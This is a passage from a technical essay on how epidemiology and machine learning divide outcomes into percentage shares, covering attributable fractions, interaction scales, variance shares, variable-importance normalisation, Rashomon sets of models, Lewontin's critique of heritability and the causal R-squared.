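An attributable fraction also leaves out cases that the exposure only made happen earlier. If smoking causes cancer at 60 in someone who would otherwise have developed it at 65, that case doesn't add to the excess in a study that follows people to age 70. Columbia Public Health's *Adjusted Attributable Fractions* distinguishes this "excess fraction" from the "etiologic fraction", the proportion of cases in which the exposure played a causal role. The etiologic fraction is larger, and researchers can't estimate it directly from data.

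Researchers often have only the separate risk ratios and must assume how they combine. *Have We Been Underestimating Modifiable Dementia Risk?* (2023), for example, multiplies them. For asbestos and smoking, multiplying would predict 50 cases per 1,000 instead of 35.

### What a forced total of 100% hides

In 1995, Eide and Gefeller proposed a way to make the fractions add up. It removes the exposures one at a time and credits each with the further cases that its removal prevents. With PAF(S) for the fraction of cases prevented by removing the exposures in S, *Estimating and displaying population attributable fractions using the R package* (2024) writes the sequential fraction of exposure j as

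PAF(S ∪ {j}) − PAF(S).

The average over all orders, which Eide and Gefeller called the average attributable fraction, is a Shapley value. For people with both exposures it gives:

| | Removed first | Removed second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestos | 71% | 11% | 41% |
| Smoking | 86% | 26% | 56% |

In either order the fractions sum to 97%, and the remaining 3% is the background case. *An illustration of and programs estimating attributable fractions in large scale surveys* (Rückinger, von Kries and Toschke, 2009) compared several kinds of fraction for cardiovascular disease in US survey data. According to Columbia Public Health, it found the average fractions the most plausible, but no empirical test could settle the choice.

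The averages add up but lose their practical meaning. Removing asbestos from smokers prevents 71% of their cases, and removing it after they have avoided smoking prevents a further 11% of the original number, but no policy prevents the average of the two, 41%. The even split also hides the most useful fact in the example, which is that one can prevent 21 of the cases by removing whichever exposure is easier to remove. Rowe, Powell and Flanders argued in 2004 that sums above 100% are acceptable because several risk factors can contribute to the same disease.

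Another difficulty is that exposures affect each other. Ferguson, O'Connell and O'Donnell (2020), in *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions*, note that a better diet prevents some strokes directly and also lowers blood pressure, so treating blood pressure afterwards prevents fewer strokes. The usual calculation, based on a single regression, does not account for this. They instead specify which factors influence which, then simulate the population after each factor is removed, including the resulting changes in the factors it influences. In data on ischemic stroke from 32 countries, the usual sequential fractions could be very inaccurate, but the average fractions were less affected because the errors partly cancelled.

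People have long misread fractions that happen to sum to about 100%. *Health Equity and the Fallacy of Treating Causes of Population Health* (Krieger, 2017) describes a famous 1981 table by Richard Doll and Richard Peto that attributed 30% of US cancer deaths to tobacco and 35% to diet. The percentages for all the listed causes summed to 97%. Doll and Peto had warned against adding them up, but readers did so anyway. Peto published an almost identical table in 1985, with a row that gave the total as "200 or more".

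Rothman and Greenland recall an example of this misreading. An unpublished paper from the 1970s attributed up to 40% of cancer to occupational exposures, and critics replied that smoking, diet and alcohol already accounted for most of the 100%. The 40% may well have been too high, but subtracting the shares of other causes from 100% couldn't show that.

Krieger also criticizes the *County Health Rankings*, which weight social and economic factors at 40%, health behaviours at 30%, clinical care at 20% and the physical environment at 10%. Making index weights sum to 100% is harmless, but the weights become misleading when officials treat them as shares of causation and allocate budgets accordingly.

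### Additive or multiplicative?

The case for the additive scale is strongest when someone has to decide whom to protect. In the teaching example, removing asbestos prevents 25 cases per 1,000 smokers and 4 per 1,000 nonsmokers, so a limited programme should start with the smokers. Ranking the groups by risk ratio would put nonsmokers first, because asbestos multiplies the risk by 3.5 among smokers and by 5 among nonsmokers. VanderWeele and Knol draw the same conclusion as the additive comparison from the 1986 data.

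Factor V Leiden is a mutation that raises the risk of blood clots about sevenfold. Oral contraceptives multiply the risk by roughly the same factor with or without the mutation, so they cause about seven times as many extra clots in women who carry it. A doctor who concluded from the similar factors that the mutation doesn't matter would be giving dangerous advice. Thompson and Zhao (2020), in *Choosing Statistical Models to Assess Biological Interaction*, quote a 2007 reporting guideline that describes a consensus for the additive scale in public health and clinical decisions.

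There are three main arguments for the multiplicative scale. It is convenient because logistic regression produces it automatically. It may also be more stable. Of 125 meta-analyses, 47% had effects that differed detectably between studies when measured as risk differences, compared with 35% when measured as odds ratios. VanderWeele and Knol caution that this difference could reflect statistical power, but if it is a real regularity, ratios are better for applying a result to a new population. Finally, ratios can help establish that an effect is causal. In 1959, Cornfield and colleagues showed that smoking was strongly related to lung cancer but not to other diseases when they used relative risks, whereas its relations to lung cancer and other diseases looked similar when they used absolute risks.

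Neither scale reveals a biological mechanism. Suppose that a disease requires two independent stages, each with a probability of 1%. One exposure raises the probability of the first stage to 2%, and another raises that of the second stage to 5%. The risk is then 0.01% with neither exposure, 0.02% with only the first, 0.05% with only the second, and 0.10% with both. On the log scale the interaction's share is 0%, which fits the biology, since neither exposure changes what the other does. On the risk scale the interaction accounts for 0.04 of the 0.09 percentage point increase, or 44%, which is also correct because some people get the disease only if both exposures are present.

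The additive scale should be the default for attributing cases, and the multiplicative scale is a reasonable choice for modelling. Researchers rarely report interactions on both scales. VanderWeele and Knol cite a review of 75 studies in leading epidemiology journals, in which 61% of the studies examined interactions but only one gave an additive measure. The simplest solution is for researchers to publish the risks for all four combinations of the two exposures, so that readers can calculate the interaction on either scale.

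### Squared units

Dividing up variance changes the scale again, because variance is in squared units. Suppose that two uncorrelated variables, X1 and X2, have correlations of 0.3 and 0.1 with an outcome. When X1 rises by one standard deviation, the predicted outcome rises by 0.3 of the outcome's standard deviation, compared with 0.1 for X2. X1 is three times as strong by this measure, but it explains 9% of the variance and X2 explains 1%. Their shares of the explained variance are therefore 90% and 10%, whereas shares based on the correlations would be 75% and 25%.

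Variance shares add up only because effects are squared, but squaring also makes weak variables look negligible. Variance is measured in squared units, so a variable that accounts for 1% of it has an effect whose standard deviation is one tenth of the output's, not one hundredth.

A well-known claim about cancer relied on a squared correlation, a log scale and shares forced to add up to 100%. In 2015, Tomasetti and Vogelstein compared 31 types of cancer and found a correlation of 0.81 between lifetime risk and the number of stem cell divisions in the tissue. They squared this to get 65% and concluded that only a third of the variation in risk between tissues was due to environment or inheritance. Krieger quotes a reply in which Weinberg and Zaykin imagined a new carcinogen that doubles the rate of every cancer, and so causes half of all cases. Because the analysis used log risks, the carcinogen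 would raise every point by the same amount and leave the correlation and the 65% unchanged.

Björk, Andersson and Ahlbom (2019), in *Commonly used estimates of the genetic contribution to disease*, calculate a share of variance and an attributable fraction for the same gene variant. The variant has a frequency of 20%, each copy doubles the risk of a disease, and people without it have a risk of 1%. The average risk is then 1.44%, so the variant accounts for 0.44/1.44, or 31%, of cases, which is the attributable fraction. For the share of variance, they assume that everyone has a normally distributed "liability" and becomes ill above a threshold. One copy shifts the liability by only about 0.27 standard deviations, and across the population such shifts explain 2.4% of the variance in liability. The variant explains only 0.3% of the variance of the disease itself, coded as 0 or 1. The attributable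 fraction is so much larger because the threshold lies far out in the tail, where a small shift doubles the number of people above it.

Raising the background risk from 1% to 10% increases the share of variance in liability from 2.4% to 6.6% but leaves the attributable fraction at 31%. Björk and colleagues advise against using shares of variance to tell the public how much a factor matters for disease. This advice is sound when the question is how many cases could be prevented, but calculating an attributable fraction also requires specifying whose risk would be lowered and to what level. In their second example, genetic differences explain 40% of the variance in liability. A quarter of the population has a low risk of 0.1%, 70% have a medium risk of 10%, and 5% have a high risk of 25%. Lowering the high-risk group's risk to 0.1% would prevent 15% of cases, and lowering the medium-risk group's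 risk to 0.1% as well would prevent 99%.

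## How the percentages depend on the sample, the model and the normalisation

After choosing a scale and a method, an analyst has one score per variable. Most analysts convert these scores to percentages by dividing each by their sum, which removes information that readers need.

### Rescaling to 100%

Suppose three variables contribute 0.45, 0.27 and 0.18 to an R-squared of 0.90 in one model, and 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02 to an R-squared of 0.10 in another. Rescaled to sum to 100%, the contributions are 50%, 30% and 20% in both models. A margin of error of 0.02 on each contribution becomes about 2 percentage points in the first model but 20 in the second, where even the order of the variables is doubtful. Reporting the R-squared next to the percentages solves most of this problem.

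The percentages also depend on how negative scores are handled. Suppose a model has one useful variable with a score of 0.10 and twenty irrelevant ones, ten of which score +0.01 by chance and ten −0.01. The scores sum to 0.10, so the useful variable gets 100%. If the software sets negative scores to 0, the sum rises to 0.20, and the useful variable gets only 50% while irrelevant variables get the rest.

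Scores that are ratios of losses should have 1 subtracted before they are rescaled to percentages, because a variable with no effect has a ratio of 1. Without the subtraction, ratios of 3, 1 and 1 would become 60%, 20% and 20% instead of 100%, 0% and 0%. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, prefer ratios because they are comparable between outcomes in different units, but note that differences in loss are more stable when the model's loss is small.

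Some software, such as Minitab in its *Relative variable importance*, sets the top variable to 100% and expresses the others relative to it instead of calculating shares of a total. In Minitab's heart disease example, the number of affected major vessels is at 100%, the variable Thal at 89.7% and the type of chest pain at 77.6%. These three figures alone sum to 267%. If the model had no other variables, their shares would be 37%, 34% and 29%. The top variable gets 100% even in a model that predicts hardly better than chance.

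### Splitting and grouping variables

Suppose that income explains 60% of the variance of an outcome and age explains the other 40%, and that the two are independent. Now suppose the dataset has no income column, but three almost identical proxies for it, such as salary, income tax and pension contributions. The predictions stay practically the same, but the shares do not:

| Method | Income | Age | Each proxy | Age, with the proxies |
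|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 60% | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| Permutation, equal weights on the proxies | 60% | 40% | 11% | 67% |
| LOCO | 60% | 40% | 0% | 100% |

Age moves from second place to first under all three methods. The analyst can restore the original 60% and 40% by treating the three proxies as a group, either shuffling them together or refitting the model without them.

Adding up the proxies' shares also works here with Shapley values, but it fails when variables interact. If the outcome is the product of three independent coin flips, each gets 33%. Two of them add up to 67%, but if the analyst enters them as a single group, they get 50%. Analysts should therefore choose groups based on the subject matter before they see any scores.

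Software can also split variables automatically. In *Equally Good, Yet Different*, Woźnica, Rogalska and colleagues (2026) found that the package H2O divides variables into bins and scores each bin separately. They then gave each original variable the rank of its best bin. This is reasonable, but it gives a variable with ten bins ten chances of a high rank. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) cites work by Hwang and colleagues in which simple choices about encoding variables changed their SHAP importance.

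### Intervals for a fixed model and for refitted models

For a fixed model, a confidence interval for a variable's importance is easy to calculate. For each test case, the analyst records how much shuffling the variable raises the loss. If the rise averages 0.5 over 400 cases, with a standard deviation of 2, the standard error is 2/√400 = 0.1 and the 95% interval runs from about 0.3 to 0.7. This interval accounts for chance in the choice of test cases but not in the training data, although a different training sample might have produced a different model.

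To include the training data, the analyst has to split the data many times, refit the model each time and recompute the score. The training sets overlap, so the scores vary less than scores from independent samples would. Burk and colleagues use a correction by Nadeau and Bengio, which multiplies the variance of the scores by

1/J + (test cases / training cases)

instead of 1/J, where J is the number of splits. With 25 splits and 90% of the cases in training, this is 0.15 instead of 0.04, which makes the interval almost twice as wide. Adding more splits shrinks only the first term.

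The bootstrap draws new samples from the data with replacement. If the analyst refits the model after splitting a bootstrap sample into training and test cases, copies of the same case can end up in both parts. A flexible model can memorize such a case, so variables that only help it memorize look useful.

Some scores also vary between runs on the same data and model. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) reports that SHAP rankings of the variables behind a single prediction can differ substantially from one run to the next. Replacing the comparison data with a few cluster centres reduced this variation, but the results could be far from those for the full comparison data, so agreement between runs is not evidence of accuracy.

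These intervals don't account for differences between importance methods. Ewald and colleagues describe a random forest that predicts daily bicycle rentals with a test R-squared of 0.90. Permutation importance and LOCO both rank temperature, season, humidity and the number of days since the start of the data among the top six variables, but in different orders. The two methods measure different things, so their results may still differ with more data.

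### Inference for the best possible predictor

Williamson, Gilbert and colleagues (2020), in *A general framework for inference on algorithm-agnostic variable importance*, define the importance of a variable, or of a group of variables, as its LOCO score when both models are the best possible. The measure of accuracy can be R-squared, the AUC or something else. This score describes the population and not any particular model, so an analyst can estimate it like any other population quantity:

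1. Divide the cases into, say, five parts.
2. Set one part aside and fit two models to the rest, one with all variables and one without the variable or group.
3. Calculate the difference in accuracy on the part set aside.
4. Repeat this for each part and average the differences.

Statisticians call this cross-fitting. It works with flexible machine-learning models because small departures from the best predictions barely reduce R-squared. If a model's predictions differ from the best ones by a tenth of the outcome's standard deviation, R-squared falls by 0.01, and if the difference is half that, it falls by 0.0025. As long as the models improve fast enough with more data, ordinary sampling error dominates, and the usual interval of 1.96 standard errors on each side of the estimate is valid.

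Williamson and colleagues tested this on simulated data, with 1,000 datasets at each of several sizes from 100 to 4,000 cases. With cross-fitting, the coverage of the 95% intervals approached 95% as the samples grew. Without it, coverage was below 95% for random forests and for a weighted combination of several models. Having many irrelevant variables also reduced coverage in small samples, but not in large ones.

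### When the true importance is zero

The usual confidence interval fails for a variable with no importance. The best predictors with and without the variable are then identical, so their sampling errors cancel. The remaining error comes mostly from fitting two imperfect models, and the standard error doesn't account for it. Tests can then classify far too many variables as important, or almost none, depending on the learning algorithm.

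Williamson and colleagues solve this by estimating the two accuracies on separate halves of the data, so that the errors can't cancel, but this widens the interval. Suppose there are 1,000 cases and both models classify 80% of them correctly. With 500 cases for each model, the difference has a standard error of 2.5 percentage points and a margin of error of 5 points. If both models were instead tested on all 1,000 cases, and exactly one of them was right in 4% of cases, the apparent margin of error would be 1.2 points. With the split, a variable that really adds 2 points would usually go undetected.

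They also suggest testing whether the importance exceeds a chosen minimum, because even a trivial contribution is statistically significant in a large enough sample. An analyst who tests twenty irrelevant variables at the 5% level should expect one false positive, so Burk and colleagues recommend correcting for multiple testing.

Williamson and colleagues applied the split method to 611 HIV variants to find which parts of the virus's outer protein predict whether the antibody VRC01 can neutralize it. They analysed about 800 sequence features individually and in 13 groups, and measured how much each group improved prediction beyond the infected person's geographic region. The sites where the virus binds to human cells were among the most important groups, with a p-value of 7 × 10⁻⁹ for the AUC. The top groups were similar for accuracy and AUC, but the sizes of the scores depended greatly on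 the measure, so the ranking is safer to quote here than any percentage.

### Many models with similar accuracy

An interval for the best possible predictor doesn't describe the model actually in use, and there may be many good models that use the variables differently. In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman called the existence of many such models the Rashomon effect, after a film in which four witnesses give different accounts of the same event.

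Suppose that Y = X1 + X2 + noise, where all three parts have variance 1 and X1 and X2 have a correlation of 0.9. The best model gives both variables a weight of 1, has an R-squared of 79%, and splits the permutation scores 50:50. With weights of 1.71 and 0.29, the squared error is only 10% higher and R-squared is still 77%, but X1 has 96% of the summed scores, or 4% if the weights are reversed. If X1 and X2 were uncorrelated, allowing 10% more squared error would only let X1's share vary from about 39% to 61%.

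Caraker and colleagues show that such alternatives are unavoidable for most kinds of model. If two variables are interchangeable in the data, swapping their roles in any model gives an equally accurate model that ranks them in the opposite order. These alternatives exist even when the algorithm has no randomness and returns the same model every time.

### Model class reliance

Fisher and colleagues propose reporting a range instead of a single score. They define "model reliance" on a set of variables as the model's loss after shuffling those variables, divided by its loss before. The analyst chooses a class of models and a tolerance, then finds the lowest and highest reliance among models in the class whose loss is within that tolerance of a reference model's loss. This range is the "model class reliance".

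Their main application is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to assess the risk of reoffending. They couldn't inspect the tool, so they fitted models to its violence scores for 3,373 defendants in Broward County, Florida. They used 500 cases to choose a flexible class of models and a reference model, and the other 2,873 to calculate reliance. The tolerance was 10% of the loss.

| | Race and sex | Age, prior convictions and felony charge |
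|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 1.09 | 2.78 |
| Loss ratio after refitting without the group | 0.94 | 1.87 |
| Range across good models | 1.00 to 1.56 | 1.77 to 3.61 |
| 95% bootstrap interval for the range | 1.00 to 1.73 | 1.62 to 3.96 |

No good model in the class has a loss that rises by more than 56% when race and sex are shuffled. The two ranges don't overlap, although their bootstrap intervals do slightly. In the reference model, the loss rises by 0.09 times its original value when race and sex are shuffled and by 1.78 times when the other variables are, so race and sex get 5% of the total. The ranges alone would allow another good model to give them up to 0.56/(0.56 + 0.77), or 42%, though there may be no single model that combines these two extremes.

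Extending the result to COMPAS requires the assumption that some good model in the class relies on each group as much as COMPAS does. The upper limit of 3.61 is also less informative than it looks, because it is the highest value that any model in the class can have, accurate or not. (Fisher and colleagues cut the ranges off at 1. A lower ratio is possible if a model uses a variable in the wrong direction, but there is then often a better model that doesn't rely on the variable.)

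In simulations, Fisher and colleagues fitted linear models to curved relations. Their intervals covered the true reliance at the intended rate up to moderate curvature, where an ordinary bootstrap began to fail. Their intervals were two to four times as wide as the bootstrap intervals. With stronger curvature both methods failed, and larger samples generally made the failures worse because the intervals narrowed around a biased estimate.

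### Importance across all good models

The range of a variable's importance across the good models depends on the two most extreme models, and *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (2023) found that it can change considerably from one bootstrap sample to the next. The paper instead estimates the whole distribution of a variable's importance over the good models in many bootstrap samples, which shows whether most good models use the variable heavily or only a few do.

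This requires a list of the good models, which algorithms can now produce for small decision trees. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) compared rankings based on the 10,000 best trees with rankings based on fewer. On the "bank" dataset, the ranking from the single best tree had a rank correlation of −0.22 with the full ranking, while the ranking from the top 100 trees had a correlation of 0.64. On a diabetes dataset, the correlation for the single best tree was 0.71. A hundred good models may therefore be enough for many purposes, but the ranking from a single model can be badly misleading.

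Considering only one kind of model can mislead too. *CASHomon Sets* (2026) compared a set of good small trees with a mixed set of boosted trees, neural networks and other models. The rescaled importance of a variable about prior convictions was near 0 or near 1 in most of the small trees, but between 0.25 and 0.6 in many of the mixed set's models. The two sets had different standards of accuracy, and the small trees often predicted worse, so not all of the difference comes from the kind of model.

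Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, compared pairs of models that make the same yes/no decisions. Across 24 datasets and 93,510 comparisons, the correlation between the two models' SHAP rankings was below 0.5 in 35.4% of cases, mostly when the models were of different kinds, such as a tree model and a linear one. Two models can both classify a defendant as high-risk while giving different probabilities, and SHAP usually explains the probability or a similar score. If the scores were identical for every possible input, marginal SHAP values would be identical too. The 35.4% is still relevant to people who receive only a decision and an explanation. But *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) cautions that low agreement between such explanations doesn't prove that the models work by different causal mechanisms.

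The percentages can also differ between models of the same kind. Boosting fits each tree to the errors of the previous ones, so if the first trees happen to use one of two correlated variables, the other has less left to explain. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026) uses this to explain why SHAP rankings change after retraining, and finds that training one very large model makes the problem worse.

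With so many good models available, an analyst can choose one for its explanation, a practice known as "x-hacking". Woźnica and colleagues measured how much room AutoGluon and H2O, two packages that automatically fit and compare many models, leave for x-hacking. For each variable, they calculated the proportion of good models that rank it among the most important few. Their index is 1 minus the largest of these proportions, so a value of 0.6 means that no variable is in the top few in more than 40% of the good models. On 28 datasets, AutoGluon's typical values were close to 0 when the tolerance was small, while H2O's were clearly higher.

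Woźnica and colleagues conclude that H2O users face a considerably higher risk of x-hacking, but the comparison isn't quite fair to H2O, because its neural networks used a different importance measure from its other models, and only its variables needed regrouping. A value of 0 also offers less protection than they suggest, because it guarantees only that all good models have one important variable in common, and they may differ on all the others.

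### Variables that nobody measured

All these sets of models use only the variables in the dataset. Donnelly, Katta and colleagues (2025), in *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness*, extend the ranges to allow for missing variables. When the missing variables are fixed at particular values, the true relation becomes a model of the observed variables alone. The analyst assumes that no such model has a loss above a chosen limit, and calculates the range of importance across all models within that limit. The method then widens the range to allow for sampling error and for differences between the groups that the missing variables define.

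In tests on four datasets with a hidden variable, the ranges contained the true importance in more than the intended 80% of cases. However, Donnelly and colleagues gave the method the true limits, which an analyst would have to guess.

They also applied it to credit data from FICO. The percentage of a customer's accounts that carry a balance seemed important when it was the only variable, but not after they added others. An external risk score remained important in every good model of the observed data. The best model was 71% accurate, and if one allows models that are 68% accurate, the range for the risk score includes zero. Donnelly and colleagues conclude that other variables could easily replace the score, which goes too far because they didn't identify any, but a bank can't rule out that such variables exist.

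## When a share supports a causal claim

Some shares support causal claims, but only if the analyst adds an experiment or assumptions about what influences what. An analyst can compute most of the percentages above without knowing what causes what, but readers tend to give them a causal meaning. If genes account for 70% of the variance in height, for example, it doesn't follow that genes matter more than food or that better food would change little.

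### Lewontin's argument

The best-known objection is the geneticist Richard Lewontin's 1974 article *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (reprinted in 2006). Lewontin argued against using heritability, the share of a trait's variance that genetic differences account for, to judge how far treatment or a better environment could change the trait. A change of diet prevents the damage from phenylketonuria, although this use of heritability implies that such inborn errors of metabolism are incurable.

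Lewontin's first example is two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, we can find each man's share of the wall by counting his bricks. But if one man lays all the bricks and the other only prepares the mortar, comparing the volumes of the two materials is a senseless way to work out the men's shares. A plant's height is like the second wall, because we cannot divide its centimetres between the fertilizer and the water.

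Geneticists usually respond by dividing the variation in height among plants instead of the height of one plant. Lewontin objects that this changes the question, which should be how each genotype responds to each environment. Geneticists call this relation the norm of reaction. Variance shares depend on the norm of reaction, but also on how common each genotype and environment is.

Suppose there are two equally common varieties of a plant. At a temperature t degrees above 20°C, variety A grows to 50 + t centimetres and variety B to 50 − 3t. The temperature differs from plant to plant with a standard deviation of 1 degree, regardless of variety. The functional ANOVA gives these shares on two farms:

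| | Average of 20°C | Average of 22°C |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of height | 5 | 21 |
| Variety | 0% | 76% |
| Temperature | 20% | 5% |
| Interaction | 80% | 19% |

The plants respond to temperature the same way on both farms, and only the average temperature differs, as in the earlier example with a shifted mean. A geneticist on the first farm would report that variety has no main effect, while one on the second would report that variety explains most of the differences.

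Holding a source of variance fixed can remove more variance than the source's share, or even increase the variance, although people often interpret the share as the amount that would disappear. On the first farm, keeping every plant at 20°C removes all the variance, although temperature's own share is 20%. Keeping every plant at 21.5°C raises the variance from 5 to 9, because A then grows to 51.5 centimetres and B only to 45.5. Growing only variety B also raises it to 9, although variety has a share of 0%. Predicting the result requires knowing the norms of reaction, the present mix of plants and temperatures, and the value at which the source will be fixed.

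Norms of reaction also cross in real data. Lewontin plots the survival of fruit-fly larvae from many genetic strains at three temperatures. A few strains do badly at all three, but most respond to temperature in their own way, and many of the curves cross. Nobody can draw such curves for complex human traits, because one can't raise the same genotype in a range of environments.

Even when a genetic difference causes a difference in outcome, it may do so in a surprising way. Lewontin imagines genes that affect skin colour in a society where employers discriminate by skin colour. The genes then lower some people's incomes, and an analysis of variance would count this effect simply as heritability of economic success.

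### The special case of additive effects

Lewontin makes one exception, for parallel norms of reaction. The difference between two genotypes is then the same in every environment, and variance shares do correspond to causes. Suppose that at temperature t, variety A grows to 52 − t centimetres and variety B to 48 − t. Variety then contributes a variance of 4 and temperature a variance of 1, or 80% and 20% of the total. Holding the temperature constant at any value removes 20% of the variance, and growing only one variety, whichever it is, removes 80%.

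This also requires variety and temperature to be independent, so the farmer must not put variety A mostly in the cooler fields.

Even in this special case, the percentages don't carry over to other farms. On a farm where the temperature varied twice as much, its variance would be 4 and the shares would be 50% each. The effects do carry over, because A is always 4 centimetres taller than B and each extra degree always reduces height by 1 centimetre.

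Lewontin thinks researchers assume additivity too easily. An analysis over a narrow range of environments can miss interactions that are large over the whole range, so the common defence that the analysis found little interaction does not show that additivity holds over the whole range. In the first example, if temperatures averaged 22°C with a standard deviation of half a degree, the interaction's share would be only 6%, although the two varieties respond to warmth in opposite directions.

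### Replies to Lewontin

Lewontin ended by asking scientists to "stop the endless search for better methods of estimating useless quantities". The sociologist Jeremy Freese accepts most of the argument but disagrees with the word "useless". In *The analysis of variance and the social complexities of genetic causation* (Freese, 2006), he writes that heritability estimates are meaningful as long as people treat them as descriptions of one population. This seems right. On the warmer farm, differences in variety do cause most of the differences in height, even if they don't elsewhere. Freese adds that many findings of high heritability have together helped overcome social scientists' reluctance to consider genes at all.

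Freese also thinks the human case is harder than Lewontin's graphs suggest, because people's genes influence which environments they end up in. Medical progress can even raise the heritability of a disease. For example, if a new treatment works only for patients who follow a complicated regimen, inherited traits that affect who manages to follow it begin to affect health. Information about genes can also have effects, such as when someone learns of a genetic risk and takes precautions.

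Another criticism is that Lewontin's graphs make the environment look too simple. Taylor (2006), in *Supplementary Electronic Materials for Heritability and Heterogeneity*, analyses another of Lewontin's examples, in which two varieties grow in soils from several locations. With invented heights for four locations, location accounts for 69% of the variance, variety for 15% and the interaction for 15%. But location isn't a measured factor such as nitrogen or moisture. The differences between locations may come from several factors, which may not be the same for both varieties, so a farmer can't tell from the 69% what to change.

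The philosopher Robert Northcott extends Lewontin's criticism in *Can ANOVA Measure Causal Strength?* (2008), using an invented example with three fertilizers and three breeds of plant. Switching from the cheap to the average fertilizer adds 30 units of height, as does switching from the average to the expensive one. Each step up in breed adds 5 units. If all nine combinations are equally common, fertilizer accounts for 97% of the variance and breed for 3%.

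Now suppose the farmer can afford only one of two changes. The first is to use the expensive fertilizer on 40% of the plants instead of a third, and each of the other two fertilizers on 30%. The second is to grow only the best breed. The first raises the average height by 3 units and the second by 5, so the farmer should change the breed, even though breed's share of the variance is 3%. The example has no interactions, so it meets Lewontin's condition, but a farmer who relied on the variance shares would still choose the wrong change.

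Northcott instead defines the strength of a cause as a comparison:

strength of C = E(C1 and W) − E(C0 and W).

Here E is the size of the effect, C1 the actual level of the cause, C0 a stated alternative, and W the background conditions, which stay the same. A cause has no single strength, because the result depends on the alternative and the background. The definition even works for one plant, which Lewontin thought impossible in general. For a plant of the best breed with the expensive fertilizer, which grows to 85 units, the fertilizer is responsible for 30 units compared with the average fertilizer, and the breed for 10 units compared with the oldest breed. Dividing the 30 by 85 gives 35%. (If the effect is a disease risk, this ratio is the attributable fraction.)

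The same problem affects correlations. Northcott (2005), in *Pearson's Wrong Turning*, points out that Karl Pearson deliberately designed the standard measures of association to have no causal meaning, although researchers now routinely use them to measure causal strength.

### Changing an input or changing the world

A causal claim can be about a model or about the world, and it can be true of one but false of the other. Suppose that a bank's model calculates a credit score from income alone, and that schooling raises income. Entering more years of schooling into the bank's program doesn't change the score, but a person who gets more schooling earns more and so gets a higher score.

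The clerk's experiment needs no assumptions about society, because anyone with access to the model can run it on any input. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) describes an argument that distinguishes a program's inputs from the corresponding features of the real world. On this view, intervening on an input means replacing its value while holding the other inputs fixed, and the resulting causal explanation is the ordinary SHAP value with marginal removal. Such SHAP values therefore have a causal meaning, but only within the program. Schooling's SHAP value of 0 in the bank's model doesn't mean that schooling has no effect on people's credit scores.

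Many published percentages are meant to describe something about the world, such as how much class size contributes to differences in test scores. Two recent methods are designed to calculate such shares.

### The causal R-squared

The economists James Stratton and Nicolaj Thor combine an experiment, which shows the effect of a variable, with ordinary observational data, which show how much the variable differs between people. Stratton and Thor (2026), in *The Explanatory Power of Causal Effects*, calculate the causal R-squared (CR²) in three steps:

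1. Estimate the average causal effect of X on Y, preferably from a randomized experiment.
2. Build the best causal model. Its predictions for any two values of X must differ by exactly the average causal effect of going from one to the other. The only free choice is a constant, which the analyst sets so that the average prediction equals the average outcome in the observational data.
3. Measure how well this model fits the observational data.

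The formula is the usual one for R-squared, with the causal model in place of the best predictive model:

CR² = 1 − (average squared error of the causal model) / Var(Y).

For a single variable with a straight-line effect,

CR² = R² − (bP − bC)² · Var(X) / Var(Y),

where bP is the slope in the observational data and bC the slope in the experiment. CR² can never exceed R², so a variable that predicts little also explains little in this sense. The two are equal when X is independent of all the other causes of Y.

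Stratton and Thor apply this to Project STAR, which randomly assigned over 10,000 pupils in Tennessee to classes of different sizes. In their observational data, which come from similar schools outside the experiment, class size predicts about 8% of the variance in reading scores. The observational slope is about five times the causal one, so the gap between them is about four fifths of the observational slope, and CR² is about 8% × (1 − 0.8²), or 3%. For mathematics, class size predicts 5% of the variance and causally explains 2%.

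If schools randomly assigned pupils to classes of the present sizes, class size would produce only about 8%/25, or 0.3%, of the present variance. The other 2.6 points or so of the 3% arise because pupils in smaller classes also tend to have other advantages, so the effect of class size widens gaps that already exist. The CR² of class size includes all of this shared part, and so would the CR² of those other advantages. CR² values for different causes therefore don't generally add up to the value for all of them together.

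Stratton and Thor describe CR² as how much variance would fall if a policy compensated everyone for the average effect of X and changed nothing else. Under this interpretation, the 3% is correct, because compensating pupils in larger classes would help many who are also disadvantaged in other ways.

The second application is about water from Kenyan springs. Covering a spring in concrete and piping the water out reduces contamination with *E. coli* bacteria. Differences in this protection predict and causally explain roughly 15% of the measured variation in water quality. But the measurements are noisy, with a correlation of only 0.46 between repeated tests. Dividing the explained share by 0.46 gives a CR² of 31%, which is the share explained after excluding measurement error. The observational and causal slopes are similar, so there is little sign of confounding.

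The third application is about salt and blood pressure. Salt has a similar effect in men and women, if anything slightly larger in women, but it explains 6.8% of the variation in systolic blood pressure among men and 0.8% among women. Stratton and Thor give three reasons for this gap. First, salt intake varies more among men, with a variance about 40% larger. Second, men's blood pressure varies less, with a variance about 20% smaller. Adjusting for these two differences alone would reduce the men's share to about 4%. Third, women who eat more salt tend to have lower blood pressure because of other factors, which hides much of the effect.

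A doctor should therefore give men and women similar advice about salt. But salt is less likely to explain a particular woman's high blood pressure than a particular man's. These results combine an American experiment with a British survey, which is reasonable only if salt has the same average effect in both countries.

CR² can be negative. Take the earlier example Y = X1 − 0.5·X2, with a correlation of 0.8, and suppose that the equation is causal. The variance of Y is 0.45. Without the effect of X2, Y would equal X1 and have a variance of 1, so X2 has a CR² of (0.45 − 1)/0.45, or −122%. X1 has a CR² of 44%, and the two together have 100%. X2 has a negative CR² because its effect reduces the variance of Y, just as smaller classes can reduce the differences between pupils when the struggling ones get them. Stratton and Thor prove that every reasonable measure of causally explained variance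 must sometimes fall when the analyst includes another variable.

CR² counts only average effects. When Y is the product of two coin flips, W1 and W2, it gives each variable 0%, because changing W1 raises Y in half the cases and lowers it in the other half. Stratton and Thor accept this as a cautious choice, since nobody can say whether an effect of X that depends on an unmeasured variable should be attributed to X or to that variable.

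### Resampling the noise in a causal graph

Gao and Zhao's method, counterfactual explainability, does count such effects. It begins with an imaginary twin. Suppose Y is a person's height and Y′ is the height of a twin who grew up in the same environment but drew a new set of genes. The share of genes is

Var(Y − Y′) / (2 · Var(Y)).

If genes don't matter, the twins have the same height and the share is 0%. If only genes matter, their heights are unrelated and the share is 100%.

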